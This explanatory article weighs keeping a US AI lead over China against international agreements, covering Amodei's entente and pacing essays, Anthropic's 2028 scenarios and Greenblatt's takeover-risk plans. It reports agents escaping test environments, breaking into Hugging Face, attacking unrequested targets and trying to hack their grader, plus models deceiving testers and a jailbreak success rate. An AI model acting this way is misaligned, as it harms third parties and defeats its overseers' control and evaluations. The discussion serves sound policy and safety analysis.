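# Keeping a wide AI lead as an alternative to international agreements

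## What an AI lead is and how it could be spent

Keeping a wide lead in artificial intelligence is a proposed strategy for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI safely. Its supporters want the United States and its allies to stay far enough ahead of China that they can slow down when a system looks dangerous without being overtaken. Critics reply that China catches up within months, which leaves little time for caution, and that only an agreement between the rivals can provide enough. Others want the widest possible lead but see no reason to slow down at all. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development of the most capable systems.

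### The frontier and who is on it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model stops being one once enough better models appear. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the very front from 2023 until at least the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that China will stay in the AI contest even if one or two of its companies stumble. On the American side, according to Gul, the contest is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others also maintain model families. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and the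 food-delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Because the follower, meaning the developer or country behind the frontier, is here a large group of companies, the size of the American lead depends on whichever of them is doing best.

### Why safety work takes time

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model on examples and feedback because they cannot write those intentions into it directly. They then have to test how the trained model behaves and work out how it would behave with more freedom than it had in the tests.

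That can go badly wrong. In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned agent activity. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, cites the break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the grader that scored their work.

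Amodei thinks that extra time would have been of little use in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. The models of that year were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers could not study those failures in them, as they can in models now. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. They would use the time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would use it to check that they had. A year or two is one man's estimate, but leads can be compared with it, and a lead of seven months is shorter than the low end.

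Recursive self-improvement reduces the time available. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which speeds up progress. Amodei sees this as the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If new models arrive faster and testing does not speed up to match, each model gets less scrutiny. Faster progress also changes the value of a lead, because if progress doubles in speed, a follower that is still seven months behind trails by roughly twice as much ability.

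A close race also puts pressure on safety work. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) warns that if American and Chinese labs were nearly level, they would feel pressure to release models faster and skip prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued more starkly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that each side in a tight race abandons caution because it fears the other will reach superintelligence first, so every month of lead matters for safety. But haste can also cause delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it seems to.

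### Three things called a lead

People use "lead" for three different quantities, so they can misunderstand each other when one means a lead in models and another means a lead in chips.

A lead, in the narrowest sense, is the number of months the follower needs to match what the leader can do today. If a Chinese model released next June matches the best American model of this December, the American lead is six months. People who say "lead" without qualification usually mean this.

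A compute lead is the ratio of the leader's computing power for AI to the follower's. That power comes from specialized chips in data centers, which developers use to train their models and then to run them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. The rest lets the United States deploy AI widely, try more approaches and support a larger range of AI companies. Parrack argues that even if both sides had equally good models, a country with nine times the compute could still put roughly nine times as many AI workers into its economy and military.

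A lead in the third sense means that a country uses AI more extensively than its rivals in its factories, offices, government and armed forces. No single number measures this use, and a country can be ahead in it even if its models are second-best.

A country's lead can be much longer in chips than in models. In *America and China*, a November 2026 article in Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang puts American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese labs in models. He also puts American compute at roughly seven times China's, and he thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. On those numbers, a Chinese lab could match the best American model of November 2026 by the summer of 2027, but Chinese chipmakers would not be competitive before the second half of the 2030s.

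Both can be true because abilities spread more easily than chips do. Export controls are the US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They affect compute directly but models only indirectly. They also have gaps. US law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies can train on American chips in data centers in Southeast Asia, as Anthropic complains.

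A developer short of chips can also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one to acquire part of that model's ability at low cost. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, though it has a commercial interest in stopping them because it sells frontier models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses distillation, talent and other ways for "compute-poor" companies to keep up. Some of these companies face rivals with ten times their computing power.

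Converting a ratio of chips into months of lead requires an assumption about how fast AI ability grows with compute. A November 2025 blog essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, or half a generation to a full generation of models. The gap that Epoch AI measured between actual models has mostly been smaller, as one would expect if techniques and outputs leak from leader to follower. The same compute lead may translate into more months once AI systems do much of the research, because a country with more chips can then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Parrack and Anthropic both expect that country's compute advantage to become an advantage in speed.

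China may well be ahead in using AI, or at least be trying harder to use it. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to work rather than build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this choice to constraints on the industry as well as to policy in Beijing.

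Astral Codex Ten describes China's plan as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chips and accept that its models trail by a year or two in the meantime. It would build those weaker models into robots, drones and missile targeting, while the better American models answer questions in data centers. Anthropic considers model quality the most important front in the competition, but grants that a country that adopts slightly weaker AI faster could come out ahead. It reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

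Fast follow makes sense only if being a year or two behind in model quality never becomes decisive. If recursive self-improvement takes the leader's models far beyond human ability while the follower's are still approaching it, the same gap could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and military superiority to impose its will on every rival. Astral Codex Ten infers from China's calm about the gap that Chinese planners mostly do not expect this. People who do expect it will care a great deal about a lead of even a few months, and will also worry more than most about what an unaligned model could do in that time.

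### Spending a lead, or agreeing to slow down

Spending a lead, or burning it, means using the time it provides to slow down and do safety work, which lets the follower get closer. A leader that insists on staying ahead can't slow down by more than the length of its lead. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and its developers discover that their newest model deceives its testers. They pause further development for four months while they find out why. If China keeps up its pace, the Americans end the pause with a model they understand better and a lead of eight months. If they had been only three months ahead, the same pause would have put China in front.

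Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible. Parrack suggests capping the compute that labs use for research and development while letting them keep deploying their existing models. A country that did this would give up some months of its lead in models but keep its chips. Parrack thinks the United States can accept that loss because "its real advantage is its multiyear lead on compute". One of the main points in dispute is whether a lead in compute can make up for a shorter lead in models.

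A lead is also useful only if it is secure. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), copying research secrets or distilling American models. Another difficulty is that AI is developed by competing companies. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI and Google do not, Anthropic gives up its commercial position and the frontier advances as before. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, though he concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult without help from governments.

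An international agreement would slow the United States and China at the same time, so the gap between them would stay roughly the same and neither would need to be ahead in order to be careful. The length of the slowdown would depend on how long both kept to the agreement, rather than on the size of the initial gap. The campaign group Pause AI, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, asks for the strictest version, an international pause enforced by a treaty that China signs.

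Under an agreement to slow down, each side would need some way to check that the other had really done so, and would have to trust the result. Spending a lead doesn't require Beijing's consent, which is a great practical advantage. But it makes only the leader's systems safer. Chinese developers remain just as free to build something they cannot control, and they reach the dangerous level of ability some months later with whatever precautions they have chosen. The leader could try to use its spare months to prepare defenses against that, or to share what it has learned about alignment, but being ahead doesn't guarantee either.

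Many people want to combine a lead with international agreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks the United States both to seek coordination with China on AI safety and to maintain export controls. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, ties any American slowdown to "reciprocal Chinese restraint", which would involve much of what an agreement would have to contain. But a government that cannot get China to sign an agreement, or does not believe China's signature would be worth much, has to rely on its lead alone. The question is then whether that lead would allow it to be as cautious as an agreement would.

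## The entente: a coalition of democracies kept ahead

The best-known plan for relying on a lead is the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in AI and bargains with other states from that position. Amodei proposed it in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good AI could do. It was then a plan for winning a contest. He made slowing down a central part of his position only in September 2026, so the date of an essay matters when people cite him.

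### The stick and the carrot

Amodei thought AI had a built-in tendency to improve health and reduce poverty, but he saw no such tendency toward peace or democracy. AI could help either side in a conflict, and it would give autocrats much better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted democracies to be in the stronger position when powerful AI arrived, so they could set the terms.

Under Amodei's plan, the coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its AI to achieve military superiority, which he calls the stick. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to more and more countries in return for their support. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 program to share civilian nuclear technology. As other countries joined, the coalition's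 worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they too would be better off if they stopped competing, took the benefits and avoided a fight with a stronger opponent.

Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. The plan is his current guess, and he thinks it would be very hard to carry out. Governments and AI companies would have to work closely together and judge the balance of threats and offers extremely well.

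An entente is an understanding between states, such as the one that joined Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. In a footnote, Amodei credits the name "entente strategy" to a forthcoming RAND paper of that title, which sets out roughly the same plan. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title, so Amodei's few paragraphs remain the standard statement of the idea. The physicist Max Tegmark, who replied to them in *The Hopium Wars*, links the term to Amodei and RAND and thinks only the machines would win such a race.

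The 2024 plan has no provision for slowing down. Amodei has elsewhere given the example of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, but in the entente passage the lead is for bargaining. The bargain may also be less attractive to autocrats than it looks, because accepting it might let in the means of removing them from power. Later in the same essay, Amodei hopes that democracies will use their superior AI to get uncensored information into autocracies and to give dissidents tools that no dictator can block.

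### One AI power or two

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a lower reported cost, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17 percent. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that restricting China's access to chips now mattered even more, although it might seem pointless if Chinese engineers could do so much with limited hardware.

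Amodei's argument starts from his guess that better techniques were making it about four times cheaper each year to train a model of a given ability. DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older for much less money, which was not very surprising given that trend. When costs fall, developers spend as much as before, or more, and get a smarter model, so the number of chips would still decide who led. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost all things to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027.

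If China obtained millions of chips, he wrote, the world would be bipolar, with very powerful AI on both sides. He did not expect the two sides to be equally powerful even if their AI was equal, because China could probably direct more of its talent and money to military uses, and with its large industrial base it might take a commanding lead in everything else as well. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and the world would be unipolar, at least for a time. Their lead might then last, since AI systems can eventually help build smarter AI systems.

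On this view, an even balance in AI already favors China, so an agreement that froze the two sides at the same level would be bad for democracies even if both kept to it. Amodei says in a footnote that everyone should have the gains in science and medicine, and that the aim is to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance. But the same chips and models can serve both hospitals and armies, so the coalition would presumably have to share finished medicines and services rather than the technology.

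The outcome so far falls between these two worlds. China has far fewer chips than the United States, as Amodei wanted, and the shortage may well have slowed Chinese labs, but their models are only months behind the frontier.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 paper on the year 2028, Anthropic attributes this closeness to loopholes and describes how the world might look with and without them.

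In the preferred scenario, Washington has tightened export controls, made American models harder to distill and sped up the use of AI at home. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When American labs make a large advance in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules and norms for AI. Their advantage attracts more partners to the coalition, which strengthens it further. The United States also gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

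In its pessimistic scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up for the gap by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese military hackers gain access to more of other countries' critical infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries because their AI is cheap and good enough.

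Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: "intelligence", the quality of a country's best models; "domestic adoption", the use of AI in its own economy and government; "global distribution", whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on; and "resilience", the ability to keep political stability while AI changes the economy. It puts intelligence first partly because better models also win customers at home and abroad. It mentions resilience but largely leaves it aside. It also dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and Anthropic expects the competition to continue without one.

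Anthropic's central claim is that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now, roughly two to three times the average gap that Epoch AI measured. It argues that Chinese labs have plenty of talent but too few chips, and that they make up for the shortage through smuggling, data centers abroad and distillation. If governments closed those routes, the difference in compute should lead to a difference in models.

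This is plausible, but Anthropic does not calculate how many months each measure would add. That depends on how much Chinese progress comes through those routes and how much comes from the researchers whom Anthropic itself calls world-class. "Lock in" is also an odd phrase for a contest that has no finish line. The paper recommends that Washington promote American AI abroad, which would bring Anthropic customers.

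Anthropic's paper describes the time gained as "breathing room" for making rules and does not propose that the leader slow down. A lead of 12 to 24 months would still cover at least the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei later said he wanted for alignment, so the claim matters to people who care more about safety than about rivalry.

### Why a Chinese lead worries them

Anthropic's main political fear is automated repression. Autocrats have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited what they could do, and powerful AI may remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and to China's sale of such technology to other autocrats.

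This is a good reason to fear autocrats having powerful AI, but a lead doesn't stop them from getting it. A government that is 18 months behind gets the same surveillance tools 18 months later. To prevent automated repression rather than postpone it, the coalition would have to make the lead permanent or use the time to change the follower's behavior. The 2024 bargain was supposed to change that behavior, but the 2028 paper says much less about how this would happen.

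A lead of a few months has clearer military value. Anthropic expects governments to field new AI abilities in weeks rather than years. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own and chain them into attacks. Anthropic used its lead for defense. It gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the developers of Firefox used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure before anyone patched the vulnerabilities.

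The reason most relevant to slowing down is that a close race puts pressure on labs to neglect safety. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions to begin with. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common jailbreaking technique to get around models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Chinese labs also often release their model weights publicly, which lets users remove any safeguards.

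These figures mostly measure whether a model helps someone with bad intentions. They are little evidence of whether a lab can keep control of a much stronger model, and the break-in at Hugging Face involved agents from an American company.

### Slowing down becomes part of the plan

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, but in foreign policy he still favored the entente. Democracies would coordinate their regulation, share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls this "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Anthropic also wrote that a wider slowdown would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each lab to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why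 Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes this as an extremely complex form of arms control.

By September, Amodei was urging the industry to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders with almost the same access to an AI company as its employees. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, report incidents and check that the company keeps its promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for competitors.

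Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking into account how hard it is to check compliance. The steps don't have to happen in that order. But Amodei thinks that until there is an understanding with China, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead.

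In November, Amodei restated these steps, with export controls staying in place. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI improves AI and how fast the frontier advances overall.

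The speed limit, the most concrete of these, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Testers would have that time to find faults in the model before it influenced its successor. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The shorter wait suggests that a company will do much less alone than it would accept under a law that binds its competitors. The lead should shrink by less than the length of the wait, since researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime, but it would shrink again with every new generation.

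Amodei now combines the two strategies. He wants the United States to use part of its lead to work on safety and also to seek an agreement with China. He asks for less from China than he did in 2024, when his goal was for adversaries to give up competing. Under his current approach, China would coordinate on safety while remaining a competitor that still cannot buy the best chips.

In January 2025 Amodei thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI would help build better AI. The speed limit would restrain that process, so a coalition that followed his November 2026 advice would give up its most promising route to a permanent advantage and depend more on export controls or an agreement.

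In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei's answer to the worry about China, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh rivalry against safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills to this end: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz is much less happy with Anthropic's own conduct. Anthropic tries to stay near the front to pull competitors toward better safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz objects that this also draws competitors into a race to superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. The same may be true between countries, because a leader that releases better models shows its followers what is possible and gives them outputs to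 distill.

### A lead in what, and for how long?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that it needs capable AI for its defense. But he finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries can be ahead in benchmark scores, cyberdefense, robotics and the number of factories that use AI. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Bauschard argues that the importance of a gap depends on whether it changes what one side can do to the other. A gap would matter, for example, if China could use AI to attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them.

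Anthropic answers part of this. It separates the fronts, says it wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, and cites Mythos Preview as a model whose abilities would have been dangerous in Chinese hands. But neither Anthropic nor Amodei explains how many months of lead in models would let one country overcome another's defenses. Without such an estimate, it is hard to tell how much of a lead the United States could safely give up.

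Bauschard supports this point with Amodei's own example of AI-driven drones. A country needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units before it can use drones in a war, and a better model supplies none of these. Bauschard sees this as a reason to worry less about models, but it can also be a reason to worry more. Amodei argued in January 2025 that China's industrial strength would make equality in AI dangerous, and a country that cannot build as many drones may need better software to keep up. Still, Bauschard's point is a strong argument against the idea that trailing by a few months in models would mean defeat.

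Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that advanced AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks and could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoid those risks. Amodei's assumption about the American side is shakier. In the same passage, he describes US companies as "carefully preventing" these risks, but OpenAI's failure to prevent them prompted the essay, and he acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. If American labs cannot control their systems either, being first helps only to the extent that they use the time to learn how.

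### Allies and outsiders

The strategy also needs a coalition, and parts of one exist. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI* describes a US-led group whose first members included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. They want to protect the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers, which is close to what Amodei asked for in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that no democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that democracies would do better to pool their land, electricity, capital and suppliers.

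Sharing the benefits has gone less well. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was blocking allies from the most powerful American models. Countries deciding whether to side with the coalition will notice how the United States treats those that already have. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, rejects the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It considers the present American government dangerous too, and objects that Amodei's company is helping to arm it. Amodei does not trust governments unconditionally, and The Decoder notes that his June essay presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny. But his strategy still gives the largest share of power to whoever governs the United States.

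Most countries would be outside the coalition, at least at first. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, argues that this makes the coalition unfit for the dangers Amodei describes. A biological weapon designed with AI would kill people whether or not their government had joined, and so might an AI system that nobody controls. Inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in rival countries, and governments are more willing to follow rules they helped write. Many poorer countries are among the most exposed because they have weak hospitals and poor cyberdefenses, yet they appear in Amodei's June essay only as recipients of benefits. Ryan wants the United Nations to begin work on verifying the safety of frontier AI, and a body broader than any one coalition to have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

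Ryan grants that verification is difficult. Negotiators spent about a decade on an inspection system for the treaty that bans biological weapons, and in 2001 the United States rejected the result. He concludes that governments should start early. He cites a better precedent in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, which covered rivals as well as friends.

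That precedent supports Amodei about as much as it supports Ryan. The agency grew out of Atoms for Peace, Amodei's model for the incentives he would offer other countries. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and offered the others civilian technology if they agreed not to build any, which resembles the entente's bargain more than a system of equals. But the five included the Soviet Union and China, and the United States had to negotiate the treaty with the Soviets.

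Amodei's plan of September 2026 partly answers Ryan's criticism by seeking coordination with authoritarian governments, but it gives no comparable role to the many countries without frontier labs. The best defense of leaving those countries until later is that it is faster. Amodei's June essay begins by comparing the way political institutions deal with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to convene its process before the next major leap in capability, which at the current rate of progress leaves a few months at most.

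## Building a margin and spending it on safety

In February 2025, four months after he proposed the entente, Amodei gave a different reason for wanting the United States to stay ahead. He told ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's podcast, that a country two years ahead of China could perhaps spend six months making sure its own AI was safe and still be eighteen months ahead. A country with no lead could not take those six months without falling behind.

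### Why level rivals keep going

Schneider had asked Amodei how he came to support export controls after long warning about AI races. Amodei answered that he worried about an even race. If the United States and China are level at every stage, both have strong economic and military reasons to continue, and only very strong evidence of danger would stop them. A government that slowed its own companies would let the other country pull ahead. Opponents of AI safety bills in the United States had made this point about China, and Amodei called it "absolutely correct".

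A level race with China also combines two dangers. China's AI may be unsafe, and if it is safe, China may use it to dominate everyone else. Slowing down does nothing about the first danger and makes the second more likely. Amodei said "there are no options" in that position.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first and 60 percent if the rival does. When the rival is rushing, you should rush too, because winning means both a lower risk and a better world if humanity survives. But if the risk is only 10 percent when neither country rushes, and the rival is waiting, rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk just to win, and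 you would probably do better to wait as well.

Evenly matched rivals can therefore have an option, provided each expects the other to take it. Amodei expected the opposite. He described relations between the two countries as "Hobbesian international anarchy", and he had heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when an American delegation raised AI safety. He thought a truly convincing demonstration that AI threatened civilization might change this. Without one, he thought treaties might make things 10 percent safer, which was well worth having but not enough to rely on.

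A lead makes a rival's decision about whether to pause matter less for a while. If China cannot build superintelligence until two years after the United States could, a six-month American pause doesn't let China get there first, even if China keeps going.

### Going faster or holding the rival back

A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Amodei expected the United States to need some of both, but he thought that the more a country speeds up, the less time it has to be careful. Export controls avoid part of this trade-off because they slow the rival instead.

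Suppose American labs will reach some dangerous level of ability in January 2029 and Chinese labs in January 2030. If American labs speed up by a year, their lead grows to two years, but alignment researchers lose a year of preparation and Chinese labs still reach that level in January 2030. If export controls delay Chinese labs by a year instead, the lead is also two years, but the researchers keep their year and Chinese labs arrive in January 2031. Speeding up may be even worse than this example suggests, because followers can copy and distill the better models.

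Amodei accepted that Chinese chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. He thought this would be too late to matter and that the controls only had to work for a few years, because he expected the critical period in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

The United States would also have to get its own companies to slow down together. Amodei thought this was the easier part, because a US law can't bind Chinese companies but can bind OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, and each can then count on the others to take the same precautions.

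He was not confident about any of this, calling export controls his best guess and adding that "it may be futile". His two-year lead was only an example, and it was more than three times the average gap that Epoch AI found. If a country seven months ahead spent a quarter of its lead, as in his example, it would have less than two months for safety.

### Two years or two months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made much the same argument in June 2024 in Situational Awareness. He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it. During that time, developers would have to find out whether they could trust systems smarter than themselves. He thought developers might need to pause for six months partway through, or move a large fraction of their compute from making AI more capable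 to making it safe.

Aschenbrenner thought the United States could "cash in" part of a two-year lead to work on safety, but that a two-month lead would leave no margin for it. With the shorter lead, American developers would fear that China was about to have its own intelligence explosion, so they would race through theirs. Within months they would have systems vastly smarter than people and no chance to slow down for the most important decisions.

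Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would come when losing part of the lead matters most. He compares the military value of a lead to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies in 100 hours of ground fighting. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that in a fast intelligence explosion even a few months might be. On this view, a country that paused for six months would still be overwhelmingly ahead if it started with a two-year lead, but if it started with eight months it would have only two left, which is his own example of having no margin.

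He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful" because of the same belief. In his view, governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand the value of winning, and a country that secretly broke the treaty could gain a decisive advantage within months. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would then get a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

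Aschenbrenner worried at least as much about theft as about the speed of Chinese research. He thought American algorithms might soon be worth as much as ten or even a hundred times more compute, but that American labs protected them poorly enough that China could steal them. If China stole a model that could do AI research, it could begin its own intelligence explosion, and it might finish first by taking fewer precautions. If a country with poor security pauses, its rival therefore gains time to use what it has stolen.

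### Plans sorted by lead time

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts five plans for surviving advanced AI by how much time each one provides. Each plan requires less political will than the one before. Plan A is a strong international agreement and provides about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company has two to nine months. In Plan D, the company as a whole does little, and a small team inside it works on safety with limited compute. In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort.

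Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show how much he thinks time and effort matter. He still recommends that people concentrate on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence. Those plans may deserve more work than a much safer one if they are more likely to happen.

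In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Marsh explains Plan B, also called "burn the lead", in more detail. The government works with the AI projects that are willing to cooperate and builds a lead of at least a year. They develop the most capable AI that people can still control, then use the lead to have those AI systems do alignment research. The plan also includes sabotaging projects that refuse to cooperate, such as Chinese ones, so it goes well beyond export controls.

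Automated research is the main reason to think that a year or so might be enough. If AI systems let researchers do three months of work in one, a one-year pause would yield three years of progress. But the researchers would be relying on systems whose alignment is still in doubt, so people would have to check the work, and checking may not speed up as much.

Marsh thinks a catastrophe is much less likely under an international agreement than under Plan B. Spending a lead on safety delays the race with China but doesn't settle it, and Marsh finds it unclear how the United States would get out of it. The United States could use AI it controls to impose its will on China and everyone else, or it could hand control to superhuman AI systems that might be misaligned. China might see either coming and escalate, possibly to a world war. The two countries could still make a deal, but years of Chinese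 chip production would have made it harder to verify. Marsh also expects Plan B to concentrate power, since leaders could cite national security as a reason to keep the best models to themselves.

Amodei's example ends with an American model that is safe and still eighteen months ahead, but a Chinese model arrives later. This is a serious objection to treating a lead as a complete plan.

### One company with a few months

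Plan C requires much less from the government, but the leader's closest competitor could be another American company rather than China. Researchers who have worked out the plan in detail assume that the leader has one to twelve months before a competitor, American or foreign, overtakes it. They also assume that its managers will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but will still lean toward continuing development. A law that slowed all American companies together would let them use the lead over China instead, which is one reason Plan B offers more time.

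Plan C has four phases. In the first, the company prepares while its models are too weak to pose a major threat by themselves or to speed up safety work much. The second begins when AI makes the company's research staff about three times as productive. Models may then be able to deceive their developers in dangerous ways, but they are also very useful for safety research. The company keeps making them more capable during this phase. In the third, it pauses and uses up most of its lead. In the fourth, it hands over to the AI systems, which develop their own successors and make the strategic decisions. The company should keep some of its lead for this last phase so that the systems in charge don't have to hurry either.

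By default, the pause starts when models are capable enough to automate both AI research and safety research. A month of pausing is worth more then than earlier, because AI does more of the safety work and researchers can study the kind of system they are worried about. Waiting much longer is dangerous, since the risk of losing control grows as models improve. *Slowing AI*, an earlier essay, gives a simpler reason not to pause too early, which is that a leading lab that uses up its lead now cannot use it later.

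There are exceptions. A company with an unusually long lead can pause earlier and still have time for a second pause. Slowing early also loses little of the lead if China progresses mainly by copying leaked American models and algorithms, because China then slows down too. American companies could then slow to the pace China would manage alone. A company might also want to stop sooner if it doubts that it can keep its models under control until the planned pause. But the plan's developers think it should probably accept some of that risk to leave more time later for making the handover safe.

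Amodei's proposed waiting period would use up a little of the lead with each new model, leaving less for a long pause near the end. But if he is right that agents may soon be able to take over much of the internet, a company that saves its whole lead for later could lose control before using any of it.

The researchers who developed Plan C think an AI takeover is arguably its most likely result, because a few months is too short for enough safety work. They recommend the plan only for a company that cannot get more time. They also expect real companies to behave less sensibly than the plan requires.

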